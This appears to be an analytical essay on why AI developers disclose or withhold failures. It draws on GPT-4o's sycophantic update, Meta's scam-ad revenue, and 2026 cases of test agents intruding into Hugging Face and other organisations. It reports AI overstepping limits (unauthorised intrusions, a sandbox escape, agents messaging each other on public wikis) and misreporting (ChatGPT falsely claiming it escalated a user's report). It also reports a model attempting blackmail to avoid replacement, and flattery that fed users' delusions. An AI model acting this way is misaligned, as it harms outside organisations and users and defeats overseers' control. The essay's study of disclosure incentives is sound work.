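OpenAI had to choose between usage figures and its own testers' doubts in April 2025, when it was updating GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training signals. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

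OpenAI's update did well in automated tests, and users in an A/B test liked it, but none of the company's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert staff who chatted with the model before release said it felt slightly off. OpenAI decided that a few people's impressions did not outweigh good test results, and it released the update.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a less flattering account, based on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four employees said people in the A/B test were more likely to return to this version every day. Three said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and it mentioned usage only in a general list of what A/B tests measure.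 If the employees are right, OpenAI's account left out the clearest warning and the commercial measure that outweighed it.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. Users quickly noticed the flattery and mocked it. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

In its first public explanation, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison quoted it on his blog and called it "relatively thin", though he was more surprised that OpenAI had published anything (Willison, 2025). On 2 May OpenAI published a longer account with details of the training, the test results and the testers' doubts, and admitted that releasing the update was "the wrong call". Willison compared this second account to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers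 write after a service fails. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy, and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good.

Withdrawing the update didn't end the problem. OpenAI went back to its March version, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just described as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept the March version because it was better at mathematics, science and coding. Some users went on having long, delusional conversations with ChatGPT that spring and summer. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to it, three of whom died, though it's impossible to tell from such cases how many crises the flattery caused.

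OpenAI didn't know how common these conversations were. Altman had received strange emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did, and he asked colleagues to look into them. But the company's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, not for users in distress. After releasing a less flattering model, GPT-5, in August, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many of them may have been ill before they used ChatGPT. Such a small share of users would barely change an average.

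Users who tried to report a problem could fail as well. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, whom the chatbot had convinced that the fate of the world depended on him. Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, found that the company's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI, and ChatGPT falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation for review. That assurance was the only confirmation he got, whereas NASA sends ASRS reporters a stamped strip.

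### Meta's income from fraudulent advertising

Few documents show a company comparing what it earns from a harm with what the harm might cost it. The clearest come from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and concern advertising, not chatbots. Reuters described them in November and December 2025, in articles collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

In late 2024 Meta projected internally that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. It estimated that it showed users 15 billion scam advertisements with clear signs of fraud every day, which earned it about $7 billion a year. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, so even if it paid that much every year, it would keep $6 billion of this revenue. In one document, Meta estimated that it earned $3.5 billion every six months from advertisements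 with a higher legal risk, and concluded that this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators.

The documents also describe limits on enforcement. Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud, and it charged higher prices to suspected advertisers below that threshold. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted advertisers was not allowed to take action that would cost more than 0.15% of the company's revenue, about $135 million.

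Meta had shown that it could do more. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut banned content's share of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue from 19% to 9%. Meta then told the team to pause and later disbanded it, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. In May 2025, an employee asked whether Meta would punish the large Chinese partners whose accounts were running many of these advertisements. A colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high".

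Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but he declined to give a corrected figure. He also said that the 0.15% was a revenue projection, not a hard limit, that Meta had no policy of acting only when regulators forced it to, and that the China team was always temporary. He said users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% over 18 months. The documents include plans to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods to 5.8% by 2027.

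Stone's objections bear on the size of the income, but they don't explain the remark about the Chinese partners. At least sometimes, Meta's staff left a known harm in place because removing it would have cost too much.

An AI developer would find this calculation harder. Meta can add up what fraudulent advertisers pay it, but a flattering chatbot brings in money only indirectly, when people return more often or renew a subscription. The developer may never work out how much of its income depends on flattery, but it could still protect that income by basing its decisions on usage figures.

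### When harmful use doesn't pay

More use earns more money only under some business models. If advertising pays for a chatbot, each extra hour of use gives the company more chances to show advertisements. If a user instead pays a fixed $20 a month and each hour of conversation costs the company $0.20 in computing, the company loses money on him after 100 hours. A user who talks to the chatbot for five hours a day would cost the company $30 a month. On these invented figures, the company loses the most money on its most dependent users. Character Technologies did spend more on computing than it earned.

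That may not stop a company from wanting them. A subscriber who feels attached to a chatbot is less likely to cancel, and a start-up may accept losses now to show investors that it is growing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message included a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement" and argues that people return to a product because it is useful.

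Business customers have more reason to dislike flattery. A bank that uses an AI model to check loan applications loses money if the model praises bad ones, and it can compare the model's advice with later defaults. A developer that earns most of its income from such customers would have a strong reason to remove sycophancy. But it could still sell a more flattering version to the public, and a business that runs a companion app may want its users to stay as long as possible.

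Scandals also limit the income from harmful behaviour, but mainly when users can see the behaviour. People noticed the April update within days because the flattery was absurd, just as they said they would quit an app that grabbed their arm. More subtle flattery may not annoy them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concerns in about 9% of the online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy that it examined, while some users valued the validation. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026 despite protests from users who found its replacement cold (Fortune, 2026), but by then only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day, so the decision probably cost OpenAI little money.

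### Profit and silence

Cheng's group argues that developers have little reason to reduce sycophancy because it increases engagement. Their experiments show that people like flattery and say they would come back for more, but the researchers studied only users, so they did not test how companies respond. The events at OpenAI are better evidence that usage figures can influence a decision to release a product. Meta's documents are better still on the decision to leave a harm in place, though neither decision was about whether to disclose a problem.

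OpenAI did tell people about the April update, in more detail than most companies would. By then users had already found the fault and OpenAI had withdrawn the update, so a report couldn't further reduce its income from that version. The case is therefore little evidence of what OpenAI would do if it found a profitable fault that nobody outside the company had noticed. There is some evidence that it doesn't hide every unwelcome finding. It worked with MIT researchers on what appears to be the trial by Fang and colleagues, and the published results linked heavy ChatGPT use to worse outcomes.

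Meta had not disclosed its estimates before Reuters obtained the documents. It had told investors that fighting illicit advertising reduced its revenue, but not how much revenue was at stake. Meta may have withheld the figures to protect that revenue. It may also have feared lawsuits and regulators, which it would have had reason to do even if the advertisements earned nothing. None of the documents Reuters described shows a manager rejecting a proposal to publish the figures for fear of losing revenue.

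Profit may discourage a company from looking for a fault more than from reporting one. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time before April 2025, and its competitor Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022, but OpenAI still had no such test in its release process. While usage was rising, nobody there had an urgent commercial reason to add one. The omission could also have been ordinary neglect in a company growing very fast. Either way, OpenAI had nothing to report until it looked, much like the firms in Polinsky and Shavell's model that never test their products.

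Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing faults that raise engagement with faults that lower it. A chatbot that invents facts or stops working annoys its users, so fixing it costs the developer no income. If developers disclose such faults promptly but are slow to disclose equally serious ones that keep people talking to the chatbot, the prospect of losing income is probably part of the reason. If they are equally slow with both, fear of lawsuits or bad publicity would be a better explanation.

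## What AI developers have disclosed, and what prompted them

AI developers sometimes disclose failures that nobody outside had noticed. In 2026, though, a victim, a journalist or a rival often spoke publicly first. The best-documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, because both Hugging Face and OpenAI have published dates.

### The Hugging Face intrusion by date

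Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The June alert is from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the contact on 17 July from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the internet without permission |
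| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, and later resumes testing |
| 8–13 July | OpenAI's agents prepare and carry out the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it without knowing the source |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring flags unusual activity on its own systems |
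| 20 July | OpenAI links that activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared three days after the intrusion ended. The company knew that an autonomous AI system had attacked it but did not know whose system it was. It advised users to replace their access tokens and said it had told law enforcement. Its customers could protect themselves only if someone warned them, so r in the reporting rule was large.

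Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face learned the source of the 11 July attack about ten days later. By OpenAI's own dates, the company took nine days to connect its models to the attack, then notified Hugging Face within about a day, on 20 or 21 July.

One team at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem in May, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July didn't know what that team had seen or understand what it meant. The intrusion began about six weeks after the team's observation, roughly the same interval as between the United crew's narrow escape and the crash of TWA Flight 514. In both cases, the warning didn't reach the people who needed it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) includes a plan to centralise the company's response to incidents.

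OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face is weak evidence of what it would do if the victim hadn't noticed. OpenAI credits its own monitoring with the alert of 19 July. But according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026), Michael Dalton, an OpenAI security engineer, told a conference in August that staff did not realise the models had broken out again until Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Either way, by 20 July Hugging Face had logs of more than 17,000 events, and outside investigators were studying them. OpenAI had good reason to expect that somebody would trace the attack, and a company gains a lot by confessing before that happens.

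### What OpenAI added later, and what it left out

In its statement of 21 July (2026), OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but did not mention the signs from May and June. Three days later, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and John Schulman, a co-founder, called for far more detail, as Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*. On 28 July OpenAI added that its models had also used accounts on four other services. In early August it explained at the conference that the trouble had begun in May.

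The August report disclosed more, including the June alert and the decision to let the test continue. According to Axios, it also revealed that the agents had read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems, and that OpenAI's training might have rewarded some of the behaviour behind the attack. Hugging Face could not have discovered most of this by itself. OpenAI was also under legal pressure by then, since 15 Republican attorneys general had told it to keep its records. A company that expects a subpoena may prefer to publish bad news in its own words.

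Forlini noticed that the report omitted the instructions OpenAI had given the agents. Fortune (2026) described wider complaints that readers still didn't know why monitoring had been so poor or why OpenAI hadn't stopped the test sooner.

OpenAI had also asked two outside groups to investigate: METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They published 91 pages on the agents' behaviour. But according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Mission Local reports that they studied the period from 26 June to 13 July, while Forlini gives 7 to 13 July. Neither period includes May. So the main evidence on what OpenAI knew, and when, still comes from OpenAI.

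In September, after the August report, outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another messages on public wikis, and then that agents had attacked RubyGems, a library of software packages, in May. Willison (2026) collected these cases on his blog. OpenAI had written in July that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion. It may not have known about the new cases, or it may have thought them minor.

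### Four developers and one contractor

OpenAI's statement led at least one competitor, Anthropic, to search its own records. Anthropic began on 23 July, two days after the statement, and went through 141,006 test runs. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company had found three intrusions into other organisations by the next day, the earliest from April. It contacted the victims on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. Neither of the two victims it reached had noticed the intrusions.

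Anthropic's disclosure is much better evidence of willingness to report than OpenAI's, because no victim was about to expose Anthropic. But Anthropic might not have looked for intrusions if OpenAI had said nothing. A larger search of about 481 million transcripts then found a fourth intrusion, which had gone unnoticed from January until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic also revealed that it had paused some training for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

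All of Anthropic's intrusions happened in tests built by a contractor, Irregular. OpenAI, Meta and Google had used Irregular too, and their models had also broken into real systems during its tests. That makes a rare comparison, because four developers had similar failures at about the same time and handled them differently:

- Anthropic searched its records and published within a week of finding the intrusions.
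- OpenAI described its case in early August, after Anthropic had named Irregular.
- Meta confirmed its case on 5 August, when The Information had the story.
- Google learned of three intrusions in July, but confirmed them only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had asked.

The engineers at all four companies were equally safe from physical harm, so shared fate cannot explain the difference. Google's explanation was that its model had done no damage and had stopped each time it identified the target as real. By that standard, these were near misses that didn't warrant a public report. Anthropic did publish a case in which its model stopped after identifying the target as real, but alongside a case in which another model carried on.

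Disclosure may also have become riskier. Anthropic published before the attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in the first week of August. If Google was still deciding then, it could see that OpenAI had faced subpoenas and demands for testimony after disclosing. Nobody had connected Google to the intrusion it knew about, so the benefit of disclosing still looked small. None of this proves that Google reasoned that way.

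Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also disclosed an incident. In 122 test runs between 25 and 28 July, it found 19 cases in which agents took unapproved action on the live internet, and some of them targeted real people. It published these findings on 4 August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The institute had no model sales to protect, but it also published at a time when others were disclosing their own incidents.

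### Bad results that developers publish themselves

Developers have also published unflattering results when there was no incident to explain. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3 model gave false answers to 33% of questions in a test about people, twice the rate of the older o1. The smaller o4-mini did so 48% of the time. A month later Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4, in a test with a fictional scenario, tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of runs to avoid being replaced. California had not yet passed its AI safety law, and no outsider could have run the tests before release.

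A frightening result can make the company that reports it look good, because a model must be capable to scheme or hack. OpenAI's figures on false answers are better evidence of candour, since no customer wants a model that makes things up. But false answers also annoy users, and OpenAI had no comparable figures at the time for flattery, which users liked.

On 20 July 2026, the day before it admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused another unreleased model. That model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Nobody outside the company seems to have forced this disclosure, but the motive is hard to judge because OpenAI made it on the day it discovered the link to Hugging Face.

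Three motives seem plausible, and all of them belong in B, the reporter's gain even if the report prevents nothing.

Reputation is the easiest motive to see. Anthropic's account of its intrusions ends with a list of ways they differed from OpenAI's, including that Anthropic had found them itself. A company that markets itself as careful can benefit from disclosing an incident, provided a competitor has just disclosed a worse one.

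Recruitment may also give companies a reason to disclose failures. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to find a way to slow AI development if progress became too fast. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned publicly over safety. Companies that hide failures could lose some of these people to competitors. Engineers' concern for strangers can therefore affect a firm that has little such concern itself, though no developer has said that it published a bad result to help with hiring.

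A company that expects regulation may also want to help write it. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, who thought the tougher rules might both prevent disasters and burden smaller competitors. OpenAI had warned in 2025 that small firms would struggle to absorb such costs.

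These gains can disappear when a company is in a hurry. Google had promised at an international summit to publish safety information about its models. In 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a "preview" and three weeks later published a six-page report that a governance expert called "meager". British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its promise, according to Fortune (2025), while the company said it stood by its testing and reporting. California has since made part of that promise a legal requirement. Developers of the most advanced models must now publish a report before releasing a new one, as Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) explains. They can still largely choose which embarrassing results to include.

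A published report can also be wrong in the developer's favour. METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In a separate assessment that month, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the acceleration.

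Such a speed-up is hard to measure, so Anthropic may have made an honest mistake. But readers of the August report couldn't have spotted the error, and METR could only because Anthropic gave it access. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it might help other developers go faster, which is the danger in Ding's model.

### What the law requires

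None of the intrusions described above is known to have led to a compulsory report. The main duties on developers of the most advanced models, as they stood in December 2026, were these:

| Law | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Begins in January 2027 |
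| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

A duty to report adds to B the fine a company avoids by reporting, multiplied by the chance that someone would otherwise discover the failure. If that chance is 10%, a $1 million fine adds $100,000. A company with Anthropic's revenue of $47 billion a year takes in the full $1 million in about 11 minutes. The European maximum fine for the same company would be about $1.4 billion, which would add $141 million at the same 10% chance.

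The reporting threshold in California's law is a more basic problem than its fines. State officials said that the Hugging Face attack fell below it. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that this is because three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require actual harm, and the fourth, for models that deceive their developer, excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it.

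KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. They think the hardest condition to meet is the increased risk of catastrophe. A developer may not know whether it meets the conditions until it investigates, yet the reports are supposed to prompt that investigation. Even a mandatory report needs to include little more than a date and a short summary.

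The public can't tell how well the law is working. Cal OES, the state's emergency office, receives the reports confidentially, and the law exempts them from public records requests, according to the text at Counsel Stack. The office's first annual summary isn't due until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". NASA also promises confidentiality to people who file aviation reports, but it publishes monthly counts of those reports.

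In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model. OpenAI denied it, and the attorney general's office would not tell Fortune (2026) whether it was investigating.

In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The state announced its next steps on mandatory standards in November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). New York and Illinois share California's definition of a reportable incident, so their laws would probably have missed the Hugging Face attack too.

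The European code comes closer, because it sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. But the EU's duties apply to models on the European market, and an unreleased model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, so this gap could be large.

### Employees, investors and outsiders

Whistleblower laws lower C for an individual. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a serious danger, and it makes the largest developers provide an anonymous internal channel. But the law's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed them to this group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). They would probably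 not cover an engineer on another team who saw agents misbehaving, or a contractor at a firm like Irregular.

Legal protection may not be enough even for the people it covers. In the earlier example, reporting cost an engineer $15,000 on average and saved her $300. If the law made her ten times less likely to lose her job and shares, reporting would still cost her $1,500. She would report only if she also cared about other people, or if somebody rewarded her.

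Securities law raises B for the firm by penalising it for withholding information from investors. On 10 November Anthropic stated in its amended S-1 that it had met the threshold in its own safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. METR had published its assessment of that acceleration five days before, so Anthropic's duty to investors may not have been the only reason for the disclosure. Securities law does not cover harms too small to affect the share price, and it requires much less of a private company that isn't selling shares to the public.

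Outside researchers and journalists make it more likely that a problem will come out even if the developer stays silent, which gives the developer more reason to disclose it early. Four people outside OpenAI found the messages on the wikis, and three of them found the attack on RubyGems. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites and found unauthorised edits by OpenAI's agents. These discoveries were possible because the agents had left traces in public places. Outsiders have much less chance of finding an intrusion into a private company's database, and no chance of finding a bad test result that stays on a developer's computers.

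Journalists can also fill in what a voluntary account leaves out. In October Anthropic described some unapproved actions by its agents without naming the websites involved. Two sources told The New York Times that the agents had submitted 20 visa applications through a form on the State Department's website. All were incomplete, and nobody processed them.

Ordinary users are well placed to report harm they can see, as they did when they mocked GPT-4o's flattery. But they need someone to receive the report and act on it. Users also can't see what happens inside a developer before release, where most of the summer's intrusions began.

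### What the Shared AI Findings Exchange would change

The draft rules for SAFE would have covered the Hugging Face attack, and they also cover certain near misses. An honest belief that the target was simulated would not excuse a member from reporting. That would settle the argument about Google's intrusions, since a member in Google's position would have had to report them to SAFE confidentially.

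Members would also have to keep the evidence, including the instructions they gave the agent, which OpenAI omitted from its August report. According to Axios, they would publish a preliminary account within 30 days "when appropriate" and an update on repairs within 90. Under the draft, members would also have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

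SAFE would mainly raise r in the reporting rule. A developer can fix its own test environment quietly, but if several developers use the same contractor, warning all of them prevents intrusions that a quiet fix would not. Anthropic's first known intrusion was in January and Google's were in May. A report in January might have prevented some of the later intrusions, but Anthropic didn't notice its own until August.

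The draft does less about C. Confidentiality would help at first, but the later public account could help a plaintiff, and SAFE offers no legal protection. Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. He may be right about companies that defend against attacks. They already exchange warnings about hackers, and their reports usually describe what someone else did to them. An AI developer reporting to SAFE would often be admitting what its own system did to another company.

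The Linux Foundation names Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the drafters. None of the five developed a model that broke into another company in the cases above, and one is the best-known victim. People harmed by a failure have good reason to design a reporting system, as pilots did, but here the harmed companies can't make the others join. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes continuous sharing among developers and researchers from formal reports to a government. SAFE would provide the sharing, with government agencies only observing.

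SAFE would also miss most of the harms in the lawsuits against OpenAI and Character Technologies, because it is for security incidents involving AI agents. A chatbot can encourage a teenager's suicide without any security breach, so its developer would have nothing to report.

### Who was hurt and who spoke first

The table below sorts the main cases. The last column is partly guesswork because it relies on timing and what the companies have said about themselves.

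| Case | Who was hurt | Who spoke first | Apparent prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Hugging Face, OpenAI | Hugging Face | Users needed a warning |
| Escape to GitHub | Nobody known | OpenAI | Unclear |
| Anthropic's three intrusions | Three organisations | Anthropic | OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic's January intrusion | Outside organisations | Anthropic | Its wider search |
| OpenAI's intrusion at Irregular | A website's owner | OpenAI | Probably Anthropic's disclosure |
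| Meta's intrusion | One company | The Information | Press report |
| Google's intrusions | Three companies | The Wall Street Journal | Reporter's enquiry |
| British institute's tests | People the agents targeted | The institute | Unclear |
| Wikis and RubyGems | The sites' operators | Outside researchers | Public traces |
| Wikimedia | Wikimedia | Wikimedia | The earlier discoveries |
| Visa applications | State Department | Anthropic | Unclear |
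| GPT-4o's flattery | Users | Users | They could see it |

The developer was the first to disclose in five of the twelve cases. All five disclosures, three of them from Anthropic, came after Hugging Face published its account on 16 July. This timing is consistent with developers reporting when silence has become risky, but equally consistent with their not having looked before and learning where to look from OpenAI's admission.

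One comparison supports the view that a company's own losses motivate it to report. The Hugging Face attack also damaged OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI went public a day after it made the connection. Google's intrusions did Google no harm, and it said nothing for about two months. But in OpenAI's case an injured company was also looking for the culprit, so OpenAI's own losses may not explain why it disclosed sooner.

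The four companies that used Irregular provide the closest thing to a fair test, though the sample is very small. Two of them spoke before the press did and two did not. If every developer had a 50% chance of speaking first, an even split would happen 37.5% of the time. If the chance were 20% or 80%, it would still happen about 15% of the time. The companies also weren't independent, since each could watch how the others fared.

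A bigger difficulty is that the table can include only disclosed failures. In July, KQED listed Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Chinese developers among those that had revealed no such events, and warned that their silence didn't mean nothing had happened. Within two months, Meta and Google both confirmed intrusions. When a developer has published nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it had no failures, never searched for them, or found some and kept quiet.
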